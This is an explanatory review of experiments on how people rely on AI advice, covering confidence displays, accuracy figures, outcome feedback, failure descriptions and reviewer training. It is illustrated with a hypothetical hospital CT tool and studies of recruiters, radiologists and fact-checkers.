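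People followed the AI more on the hard dates if it had agreed with them more on the easy-seeming ones. Switching was about half a standard deviation higher at the highest level of earlier agreement than at the lowest, and overall agreement was about a third of a standard deviation higher. The difference appeared whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. People also thought the AI that agreed with them more was more accurate, competent and reliable, though it had made exactly as many mistakes as the others.

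Judging an AI by how often it agrees with her is a bad habit for a reviewer. An AI that shares her confident mistakes will seem excellent to her, even though its errors are the ones she is least able to catch. An AI that is right where she is wrong could help her most, but she may think it is faulty because it disagrees with her.

Lu and Yin's second experiment shows that a single accuracy figure can stop people from relying on an AI because it agreed with them earlier. Before judging the hard dates, 466 people learned the AI's score on the first 20, either 50% or 80%. The score affected their reliance by roughly a third of a standard deviation, and earlier agreement no longer had a detectable effect. People who saw a score of 80% still considered the AI more competent if it had often agreed with them, but they did not follow it more. Perhaps an AI that had often disagreed with them and still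 scored 80% made them doubt their own ability. This is the best case for giving reviewers an overall figure, since without one they may rely on a worse guess.

An accuracy figure can also lead reviewers to ignore useful evidence. If the AI disagrees with a skilled reviewer on a case the reviewer finds obvious, that is evidence that the AI has made a mistake, but Lu and Yin caution that people who rely too heavily on the overall score may stop using it. People did respond to such disagreements in Lu and Yin's third experiment, which showed no scores. Among 308 people who had agreed with the AI about equally often, disagreements on cases where they felt sure reduced their reliance on it, but only if they had also felt sure on the cases where they and the AI agreed.

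### Learning the outcome of each case

A reviewer who learned the true answer after every decision would see which outputs were wrong, and might learn to recognise them. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) tested this feedback in two experiments with 800 and 711 people. Participants estimated how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some learned each couple's actual decision before moving on to the next couple. Some also saw charts of the factors behind the AI's estimates.

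The researchers measured reliance as how far a person moved towards the AI's estimate, divided by the initial gap between the two. Someone who went from 40% to 60% when the AI's estimate was 80% would score 0.5. Outcome feedback raised this measure by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It reduced people's errors by about half that amount in the first experiment, and in the second the reduction was too small to distinguish from zero. The charts had a weaker and less consistent effect on reliance and no detectable effect on accuracy.

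The results for people who saw no charts suggest why accuracy improved so little:

| | No feedback | Feedback after each case |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates that improved after seeing the AI's | 57% | 57% |
| Average reduction in error when they improved | 31% | 43% |
| Estimates that got worse | 21% | 23% |
| Average increase in error when they got worse | 62% | 72% |

With feedback, people moved further towards the AI, whether this helped or hurt. Their answers were slightly more accurate overall because the AI was usually closer to the truth than they were. They did not become noticeably better at choosing when to move, and with only ten scored couples they had little chance to find a pattern in the AI's mistakes.

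Feedback also led people to overreact to single failures. When following the AI had made someone's estimate worse, that person tended to rely on it less when judging the next couple, and that estimate tended to be less accurate. The couples were unrelated, and the AI was still more accurate on average. Ahn and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it is less certain than their main results.

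Many reviewers could not get this kind of feedback anyway. Ahn and colleagues give the example of predicting whether someone will develop a disease, where the answer may come years later. Lu and Yin point out that some decisions make it impossible to learn the answer, such as when a college rejects an applicant and never finds out how that student would have done there.

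## Telling reviewers where the AI fails

Reviewers who cannot use outcomes to find out where an AI goes wrong may be able to find out from whoever tested it. For example, six of the imaginary CT tool's ten errors on 100 scans are on the 20 blurred ones. If the radiologist has time to reread 20 scans closely, the blurred ones will contain six errors, while 20 picked at random will contain two on average.

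She could learn which scans to reread from a confidence figure beside each reading, from the tool's accuracy on similar scans, from a written warning about blur, or from practice on scans that the tool misread. Researchers have tested versions of all four, again mostly on lay people.

### Confidence and accuracy on similar cases

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compares an overall accuracy figure with two figures that vary from case to case. In the study, 272 American adults judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and working hours. One group worked alone, and four groups saw the answers of an AI that was right about 32 of the 40 people. Of those four, the first saw only the answers, and the second also learned beforehand that the AI was right 80% of the time. The third saw the AI's confidence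 in each answer, and the fourth saw its accuracy on similar people next to its overall accuracy.

The AI was a random forest, a program that averages the estimates of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of simple questions, such as whether a person works more than 40 hours a week, until each case reaches a small group called a leaf. The AI's confidence was the average probability that its trees gave to its answer.

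To estimate the AI's accuracy on similar people, the researchers trained one more tree to predict whether the AI would be right. They used the AI's training data, but replaced each person's income label with a label recording whether the AI had classified that person correctly. The AI had classified 90% of these people correctly, so a tree could have reached 90% accuracy by predicting success every time. To prevent this, the researchers balanced the data to contain equal numbers of successes and mistakes. The tree sorted people into leaves by the traits that helped it predict whether the AI was right. For each new person, participants saw the share of people in the same leaf whom the AI had classified correctly, for example 82.5%. This was a rough guide, since the tree's own predictions were only 66% accurate.

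| What people saw | Mean score | Gain over people without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% | 1.0 points (not significant) |
| Answer and overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% | 1.6 points (not significant) |
| Answer and confidence | 82.5% | 4.5 points (significant) |
| Answer and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 3.5 points (significant) |

Behzad and colleagues say in their discussion that every kind of performance information improved people's decisions. Their regression does not support this for the overall accuracy figure of 80%, because the gain of 1.6 points is smaller than its standard error of 1.7. The evidence for the other two figures, the AI's confidence and its accuracy on similar people, is also a little weaker than it appears in the table, because the tests compare each group with people who had no AI. Compared with people who saw only the AI's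 answer, those who also saw its confidence scored 3.5 points higher, and those who also saw its accuracy on similar people scored 2.5 points higher. The 2.5-point difference could easily be chance. Still, both groups scored slightly above the 80% they would have got by copying the AI. In the loan and face experiments, people given an overall figure did not do better than they would have by copying the AI.

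The researchers chose the cases so that half of the AI's mistakes came with a suitably low figure and half with a misleadingly high one. The next table shows how each kind of information changed the odds that people followed the AI, compared with seeing only its answer. A value of 1 means no change.

| Added information | AI right | AI wrong, low confidence | AI wrong, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
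| Overall accuracy of 80% | 1.3 | 1.4 (not significant) | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Confidence | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar people | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The overall figure seems to have made people a little more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. The case-level figures helped people accept more right answers and reject more of the wrong ones that came with a low figure. But when the AI was wrong and the figure was high, showing people the AI's confidence nearly tripled the odds that they followed it, and showing its accuracy on similar people nearly doubled them.

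These effects roughly cancelled out, so neither case-level figure detectably changed how often people followed the AI when it was wrong. The higher scores came mainly from right answers that people would otherwise have rejected. For a hospital that relies on review to catch missed haemorrhages, this is a much weaker result than it might expect from the scores. The hospital might do better if most of its tool's errors came with low confidence, whereas Behzad and colleagues designed their experiment so that only half did. A hospital could check how many of the tool's errors on its own past cases came with low confidence before deciding to display the figure.

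Behzad and colleagues suggest that accuracy on similar people calibrated trust slightly better than confidence did, but the differences were not significant. They also picked cases in which the two figures fell on the same side of 80%, so the experiment could not show which is better at identifying errors. Participants learned the right answer after every case, including ten practice cases, which gave them more chances to test the figures than most radiologists would have.

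### When the displayed confidence is misleading

An AI's confidence figure is calibrated if, for example, answers shown at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the figure is too high or too low. In the first experiment, 126 people identified photographs as New York, Chicago or San Francisco, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average displayed confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for a second and 80% for a third.

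People adopted the AI's advice 40% of the time when its average confidence was 60%, 57% when it was 70%, and 70% when it was 80%. The calibrated AI helped most, raising people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points. The underconfident AI raised it by only 6.5 points because people rejected more correct advice, and the overconfident AI raised it by only 7.2 because they accepted more wrong advice. Only about a quarter of the people with a miscalibrated AI noticed a problem.

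In a second experiment, another 126 people read whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also learned the right answers during ten practice cases, and were then told the AI's overall accuracy. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem, but they did not perform detectably better than people without this help. Those with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often, so their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, compared with 7.2 for people without the help, a difference well within chance. Those with the underconfident AI hardly changed their behaviour.

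People could have corrected for the bias by adding or subtracting ten points. Instead, they came to distrust the AI's answers as well as its confidence, although the answers were as accurate as before. A warning that a tool is overconfident may therefore make reviewers more suspicious of everything it says, much as a low accuracy figure would.

To help a reviewer find errors, an AI's displayed confidence also has to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. An AI that was right 70% of the time and displayed 70% beside every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but the reviewer would learn no more from those figures than from the overall accuracy. Li and colleagues define calibration by comparing average confidence with average accuracy, so an AI could meet their definition without being less confident in its wrong answers.

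Displaying an AI's confidence can make a weak AI more harmful. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 online workers classify distorted images with help from one of three AIs. With the most accurate AI, displaying confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14%. With the least accurate, it lowered them by 23%, and people changed their answers more often. The least accurate AI also had the worst-calibrated confidence, so the researchers could not tell whether poor calibration or low accuracy caused the drop. The confidence display also showed the AI's other candidate answers in paler shades of green, so confidence was not the only difference between the displays.

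Showing people an AI's probabilities can help them and still leave them less accurate than the AI alone. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023), 201 people identified plants and animals from an AI's ranked suggestions. Those who also saw the probability of each suggestion were right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not. Anyone who always took the top suggestion would have been right 59% of the time.

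The reviewer first has to know what the AI's confidence score measures. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged radiographs alongside an AI confidence score from 0% to 100%. The score measured how far the model's probability, p, was from an even split, calculated as |2p − 1|. If the CT tool used this formula, a reading with a 65% chance of being right would be shown with 30% confidence. A radiologist who took that to mean a 30% chance of being right would reject a reading that was almost twice as likely to be right as wrong.

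### Describing limitations in advance

A hospital could also describe the tool's weaknesses before anyone uses it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested several such briefings on 418 British adults. Each person saw 15 images of skin lesions, each shown with an AI's melanoma score, a reliability score for how closely the image resembled the AI's training data, and a map of the pixels that had most influenced the result. People rated how much they trusted each prediction and how trustworthy and accurate they thought it was.

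One group saw no example predictions beforehand. A second saw confident predictions, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The limitation group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's output, although the lesion was the same. Ventura and colleagues then compared each person's ratings with six measures of the AI's performance, such as its accuracy on the cases that person had seen.

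They conclude that only the limitation briefing reliably affected calibration, and only for the case-by-case ratings. "Reliably" is a generous description, since the limitation group differed from the group without examples on three of the six measures for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. That comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the warning, because the limitation group had seen both the examples and the warning. People who saw the same examples without the warning gave ratings that were not detectably different from the limitation group's, so the warning may have added little.

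Surprisingly, people in the limitation group trusted the predictions more than people who had seen no examples, with ratings of about 73 out of 100 compared with about 67. A developer who admits weaknesses may seem more credible, or the examples may have made the display easier to understand. Either way, a hospital should not assume that describing a tool's limitations will make its staff more cautious.

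The cases people saw affected calibration far more than the briefing did. Ventura and colleagues divided the cases into five sets, and the AI did better on some than on others. Which set a person saw explained 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was, and 33% for estimated accuracy. The briefing explained about 3% of each. The researchers take this as a sign that people noticed how well the AI was doing.

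That is only part of the explanation, because most of the performance measures also changed from set to set. Someone who answered 70 every time would look well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on another. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the briefing explained another 5.4%. Experience with the AI still mattered, but probably not ten times as much as the briefing. People also did not become better calibrated as they worked through their 15 cases.

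Ventura and colleagues measured how lay people rate an AI after a warning. They did not ask anyone to accept or reject a diagnosis, so their experiment does not show whether the warning would help a reviewer decide which outputs to override. Their warning that rotation can change the result would also be hard to apply to a finished image, because it does not help a reviewer recognise when rotation has changed the result.

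General warnings have failed with professionals too. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for sonographers, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. They had no information about which readings to suspect.

### Failure patterns that people can use

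Some patterns of failure are easier to remember and use than others. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the line between the inputs an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. They focus on two properties of this boundary. Parsimony is how simply it can be described, and stochasticity is how unpredictably the AI fails within that description. "It fails on blurred scans" is a parsimonious description. "It fails on blurred scans of patients over 60, unless they come from the newer scanner" is less parsimonious. The CT tool's failures are also stochastic. It is right on 70% of blurred scans, so a radiologist who overrode it on all of them would do more harm than good.

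In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, people worked best with AIs whose failures were simple and predictable. A hospital might therefore get better results from a slightly less accurate tool if its radiologists could learn where it fails, but the benefit would last only until a new version started failing in different places.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) makes a similar case for simpler AI, based on an experiment with a combat game. The researchers gave the game's AI hidden faults. One version stopped attacking when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood the rule could prevent the failure by drawing enemies away from that corner. A radiologist who knows about blur can similarly order a new scan instead of deciding whether to believe a reading of the old one.

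Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested whether people can use a failure pattern someone else has found. Developers often know about such patterns but cannot fix them, because a fix can require a lot of new data and can cause failures elsewhere. The experiment had 225 participants and three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, one group worked alone, another saw answers from a simulated AI, and a third also saw a description of the AI's behaviour on the types of case it handled badly.

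Everyone who used the AI was told it was 90% accurate. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five from one weak category and one of five from another. In the fake-review task, the weak categories were reviews of fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. On the ten cases from weak categories, the third group read a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

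People with the descriptions beat people without AI by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds. There was no difference on satellite images, where people were already right about 90% of the time. The descriptions did not produce a significantly higher overall score than the AI's answers alone in any of the tasks, although with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest gain.

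The bird task gives the clearest example of a description helping people catch errors. Participants working alone could usually tell two kinds of woodpecker apart, but they did significantly worse when they saw the AI's answers, which were mostly wrong. Those who also read that the AI often confused the two species did about as well as people without AI, because they already had the skill to correct the mistake and the description gave them a reason to use it.

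The results for fake reviews were different. There were only two possible answers, so if the AI was right 20% of the time on reviews with many exclamation marks, the opposite answer was right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on flagged ones would have got 26 of the 30 right. But every group scored below the 22 the AI got on its own, and the descriptions made no detectable difference on the flagged reviews. Most of the improvement came from ordinary reviews, which had no description, perhaps because people took the lack of a warning as a reason to trust the AI.

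A hospital could avoid this problem by telling reviewers what to do as well as how often the AI fails. If the radiologist is told only that the tool is right on 70% of blurred scans, she has to work out what that means for the scan in front of her. An instruction to read blurred scans herself before looking at the tool's answer would be easier to follow.

Cabrera and colleagues also asked people how much they trusted the AI, and the descriptions made no significant difference to their answers, even in the bird task. Trust ratings like those Ventura and colleagues collected can therefore fail to show a change in how people use an AI.

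An explanation of an AI's answer is a poor substitute for a description of where the AI fails. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw an AI's answer. After they also read its explanation, their confidence had risen, but their accuracy was 49%.

### Training reviewers on the AI's mistakes

Reviewers could also learn where the AI fails by practising on its mistakes, although they may need help to see the pattern. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study in which people looked at examples and wrote their own descriptions of where an AI was weak or strong. Only half of them described this correctly, and those who did made significantly better decisions afterwards.

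In the 2023 paper, the researchers automated the descriptions. Their program uses records of how people decide with and without the AI to look for groups of similar cases in which people would make fewer mistakes if they always used the AI's answer or always ignored it. It therefore skips cases where the AI is weak but people already ignore its answer. A language model then describes each group in words by comparing cases inside the group with similar ones outside it. Trainees practise on these groups, read the descriptions and review the cases they got wrong.

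The researchers tried this on people who had to say whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light:

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with the AI, no training | 77.2% |
| People with the AI, after training | 82.6% |

The improvement over untrained people was statistically significant, and trained people were also faster, taking 5.9 seconds per photograph instead of 7.8. Training based on groups from an older method brought accuracy to only 80.4%, which was not significantly better than no training, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

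The untrained people had read a card giving the AI's accuracy on several types of photograph, including 90% on those with more than five traffic lights, 62% on those with one to four and 86% on those with none. These figures are accurate but nearly useless for the task, because someone who knew how many traffic lights there were would not need the AI. Accuracy by type of case helps only if the reviewer can recognise the type without already knowing the answer. A radiologist can use the tool's accuracy on blurred scans, because she can see the blur, but she cannot use its accuracy on small haemorrhages that she has yet to find.

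The same training had no effect on multiple-choice exam questions, where people used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They were right 75.0% of the time without training and 74.4% with it. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's explanations often included statements that it could not answer, so people already had a sign of when to be careful. People working alone were also about 20 percentage points less accurate than the model, so they had less to contribute when they disagreed with it.

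Badly designed training may do harm. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tried to teach people when to rely on an AI by having them look for faults in its reasoning. The 234 participants judged hotel reviews with an AI that was right 80% of the time and highlighted the words behind its answer. Between two rounds of ten reviews, most participants worked through eight practice reviews in which they corrected the highlighting, said whether the AI was right and then saw the correct answer.

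After the exercise, people's accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When they disagreed with the AI and it was right, they adopted its answer 30% of the time, down from 38%. They also got no better at keeping their own right answer when the AI was wrong, which they did 61% of the time, down from 64%. The changes in reliance did not differ significantly from those in a control group that spent the same time on ordinary reviews, so tiredness may account for part of the drop.

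The exercise also made the AI look less accurate than it was. Half of its practice answers were wrong, compared with a fifth in the main task, and nobody told the participants its real accuracy. They already underestimated it, guessing that it had been right on about six reviews in ten. A hospital that trains radiologists on the tool's failures has to show them more failures than they would normally see, or they would see too few to find a pattern. It should therefore also tell them how rare failures are in normal use.

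All of these training experiments used participants recruited online, and professionals may learn differently. A radiologist should recognise a type of scan and correct a wrong reading more easily than a lay person, but she may be less willing to change how she works. Recent research on professionals has documented the problem more than it has tested this remedy. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* warns that AI assistance can lead pathologists into errors that matter for patients, and that young pathologists are the most vulnerable. The researchers recommend teaching them about the AI's limitations early and showing confidence measurements, but say that a dedicated long-term study would be needed to find out how confidence scores affect pathologists' training.

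## How reviewers respond to an AI with a strong record

When a CT tool has an excellent test record, some radiologists may read scans less carefully because the tool so rarely needs correcting. Others may keep overruling it even though it is right more often than they are. A remedy for one reaction can make the other worse. For example, a warning about the tool's mistakes might make inattentive radiologists read more carefully, but it would also encourage those who already overrule the tool too often.

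### When checking stops being worth the effort

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) explains the loss of attention with a simple model. A recruiter has to decide whether to interview an applicant, who is either good enough or not. The recruiter learns from an AI's signal how likely the applicant is to be good enough. The recruiter can act on that probability alone, or spend effort, C, studying the application to find out for certain.

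The signal, s, is a number between 0 and 1. Its probability density is a × s^(a−1) for good applicants and a × (1 − s)^(a−1) for the rest, where a is the AI's precision. At a = 1 the signal carries no information, and as a grows the signal becomes almost perfect. If a share p of all applicants are good, the probability that this one is good is:

s^(a−1) × p / [s^(a−1) × p + (1 − s)^(a−1) × (1 − p)]

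A right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, so studying the application yields 1 − C. Choosing the likelier answer without studying the application yields the probability that this answer is right. The recruiter therefore studies an application only if the probability that the applicant is good lies between C and 1 − C, or between 20% and 80% if C is 0.2.

A more precise AI pushes more of these probabilities towards 0% or 100%. The recruiter then studies fewer applications and misses any mistakes the AI makes on the rest. Dell'Acqua shows that the recruiter's accuracy can fall as the AI improves, then rise again as the AI nears perfection. The table applies the model to a case where half the applicants are good and C is 0.2.

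| AI's own accuracy | Applications the recruiter studies | Recruiter's final accuracy | Recruiter's payoff after the cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98% | 99.7% | 0.80 |
| 80% | 45% | 95.6% | 0.87 |
| 95% | 9% | 98.2% | 0.96 |

The recruiter is better off with each improvement in the AI, even when accuracy falls. Being less attentive makes sense for the recruiter, but the extra mistakes harm the employer.

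The model also implies that recruiters who underestimate the AI make better decisions, because they study more applications. This result depends on the assumption that careful study always gives the right answer, so it doesn't by itself justify hiding a good test record from reviewers. A radiologist can study a blurred scan for an hour and still misread it. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the assumption rules out cases where the AI is more accurate than the person.

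### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and paid them their usual rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged whether 44 applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview for a software job. The applications came from an international skills survey that had measured mathematical ability, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers.

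One group worked without AI. The other groups had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a "perfect" one that reported the true answer. These groups' instructions stated how accurate their AI was. Everyone judged four applications alone and eight more with their assigned AI, if they had one, and learned the right answer after each. The results below cover the remaining 32 applications, which came without feedback, and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Each AI group's accuracy and time figures are the average without AI plus the estimated effect of that group's AI.

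| AI | Recommendations followed | Right decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs were less accurate, but the evidence is weak. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, the gap was about 0.2 points and borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). The difference in time is much clearer, although the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application did not differ significantly.

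"Falling asleep" is also an odd description of the group with the 85% AI. These recruiters spent about as long on each application as those without AI, while the group with the 75% AI spent longer. If they had stopped paying attention and accepted every recommendation, they would have been right about 85% of the time. The averages imply that they rejected more than a fifth of the AI's right recommendations and accepted about half of its wrong ones, so the group both overruled the AI too much and trusted it too much. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was right more than 99% of the time rejected 15% of its recommendations.

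The same calculation for the 75% AI implies that recruiters rejected about 95% of its wrong recommendations. This is hard to believe because they were wrong on more than a quarter of applications when they had no AI, so the published averages for this group warrant some caution.

The AI's effect seems to have depended on the recruiters' experience. Those who reported a lot of experience in hiring gained about 3 points from the 75% AI, while the others gained almost nothing. With the perfect AI, the experienced recruiters gained 11 points and the others 17. Dell'Acqua suggests that the experienced recruiters were more inclined to think for themselves, which helps only when the AI makes mistakes.

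The experiment cannot show how disclosing an AI's accuracy affects reviewers. Every group with an AI learned how accurate it was, and the instructions variously said that it had performed "well", "very well" or "extremely well" in the past. Recruiters with the 75% AI may therefore have worked harder because of the figure, the wording, the failures they had seen in the practice rounds, or some combination of these. Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiment avoided this problem by giving every group the same AI predictions. The recruiter experiment gives a hospital no good evidence that concealing a tool's record would keep its radiologists alert.

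Paying reviewers for accuracy might help. Dell'Acqua proposes stronger incentives, and *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gives this some support. In five experiments, people who could get AI advice almost stopped answering "I don't know", although the advice was usually wrong. When people were rewarded for accuracy, they asked for advice less, overrode it more and gave more right answers. But they still said "I don't know" far less often than people who had no AI.

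### Overruling an AI that is confident and right

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026), 1,501 American adults each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. With each statement, they saw GPT-4o's calibrated estimate of the chance that it was true.

Reviewers are unlikely to get better information about an AI in practice than these participants had. Participants knew that the AI's probabilities were calibrated and had to answer questions showing that they understood this. They could search the web, learned the right answer after every statement, and earned 35 cents for each one they got right, with a chance of winning another $20. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% if they had simply copied the AI.

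These averages are nearly equal, but the results differ greatly between statements. Agarwal and colleagues define V(x) as the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing that the AI gives it probability x of being true. The AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | People who see that probability are right |
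|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 65% | 65% | 67% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it gave a statement between about a 33% and a 69% chance of being true, and worse outside that range. Someone who combined all the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy its answer. Moehring said in an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true.

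People put in less effort when the AI was sure, spending about 40% less time on a statement marked 100% than on one marked 50%. The researchers estimate that this made people's own judgments about 3 percentage points less accurate on statements the AI rated as probably false, but had no detectable effect on their accuracy overall. In this experiment, reduced attention did much less harm than overruling the AI.

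### Who should see the AI's probabilities

Designers can also use V(x) to predict how accurate people would be under other arrangements, without testing each one. This works if people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on how the designer arrived at it. Suppose half the statements have a probability of 24% and half have 81%. People who see these figures should be right 76% of the time (the midpoint of 73% and 79%). If they saw only the overall average, about 52%, for every statement, they should be right about 63% of the time. V(x) is convex, meaning that its curve bends upwards, so it is best to show people the exact probability for each statement they judge.

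The researchers predicted the results of five arrangements, then tested them on a new group of people, who each judged 40 statements. In the two arrangements with automation, the AI's answer was used whenever the AI was confident, and people judged only the remaining statements. In the "stoplight" arrangement, people saw one of three probabilities, which meant likely false, uncertain or likely true.

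| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automation; people see the AI's probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automation; people judge the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People judge everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People judge everything and see the stoplight | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People judge everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

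The predictions were at most 1.6 points off. The largest error was for people without AI, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also easier for people.

When people judged every statement, seeing the AI's probability made them about 3.5 points more accurate. When they judged only the uncertain statements, it added just 0.2 points, which could be chance. The AI's confidence was most useful for deciding which statements people should judge. A hospital might therefore gain more by using a tool's confidence to choose which scans a radiologist reviews than by printing it beside every scan. But some of the tool's readings would then go unreviewed, which a hospital may be unwilling or unable to allow.

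### Overrating oneself or underrating the AI

A reviewer who overrules a better AI may overrate her own judgment or underrate the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues tried to separate these causes by comparing fact-checkers' judgments of statements with and without the AI's probability. They found that the fact-checkers mostly overrated their own judgment. For example, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Correcting this bias would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, out of a possible 2.2, while correcting their response to the AI would have added only 0.1.

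An earlier radiology experiment suggests the opposite. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities for various conditions. Five specialists in chest radiology supplied the reference diagnoses. The AI beat 78% of the radiologists on a standard measure of how well a reader separates ill patients from healthy ones. When radiologists saw its probabilities, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate.

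Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and got worse when it was uncertain. They also took about 4% longer with AI, so they had not stopped examining the images. Giving a random subset of them bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference to these results.

The researchers found that radiologists gave their own judgment roughly the right weight but gave the AI far too little. They also treated the AI's reading as independent evidence, although both were looking at the same X-ray. The bias behind the fact-checkers' mistakes was different, and so is its remedy. In a common model of how people combine evidence, a person's final odds are:

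(own odds)^c × (AI's odds)^b

The weights c and b should both be 1 if the two pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose the chance of bleeding was 50% before the scan, the reviewer's own evidence supports a 20% chance, and independent evidence from the AI supports a 90% chance. The correct combined probability is 69%. The table shows what each study's weights would imply in this invented case.

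| | Fact-checkers | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on own evidence (c) | 1.6 | 0.88 |
| Weight on the AI's evidence (b) | 0.8 | 0.26 |
| Final probability of bleeding | 39% | 34% |
| After correcting only the weight on own evidence | 59% | 31% |
| After correcting only the weight on the AI's evidence | 49% | 73% |

Both kinds of reviewer would wrongly overrule the AI. To decide correctly, the fact-checker would need a more accurate opinion of her own ability, while the radiologist would need to take the AI more seriously.

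Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This is plausible, since radiologists have spent years reading X-rays. But the two experiments also differed in their tasks, AIs and estimation methods, so the contrast may have other causes.

The radiologists saw the AI's test record before they began, so if they undervalued the AI, showing them the record was not enough to prevent it. They read about its performance on various conditions and how it compared with radiologists in earlier research, and they saw its output on 50 example patients. In a survey afterwards, only 16% said they considered it inaccurate. It seems that a reviewer can believe an AI is good and still give it too little weight when it contradicts her about a particular X-ray.

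### Should reviewers know their own scores?

A reviewer who overrates herself might benefit from seeing her own test results as well as the AI's. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that He, Kuiper and Gadiraju studied 249 people and found that those who overestimated their competence relied on AI too little. Ma and colleagues found that people whose confidence matched their ability used AI more sensibly and got better results with it.

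A reviewer's confidence alone is a poor guide to how much they should rely on an AI. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who were more confident in their own planning used less of an AI's advice. Whether this is sensible depends on how well they actually plan. In the radiology experiment, neither experience nor skill without AI reliably predicted who would benefit from it. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis by Martin in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more from AI.

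That is promising, but it does not prove that giving radiologists their scores would help. Those who see themselves realistically may just be better at weighing evidence. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) notes that earlier research mostly changed what the AI displayed, and often treated people's self-confidence as fixed.

An overall score for the reviewer has the same weakness as an overall score for the AI. In the second fact-checking experiment, people without AI were right 69% of the time, and the AI alone was right about 73% of the time. A reviewer who knew only these two scores should copy the AI every time. She would then be right slightly more often than people who saw the AI's probability for each statement, but she would also copy the AI on statements where it was uncertain and people were more accurate. To know when to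 overrule it, she would need to know her own accuracy on those statements.

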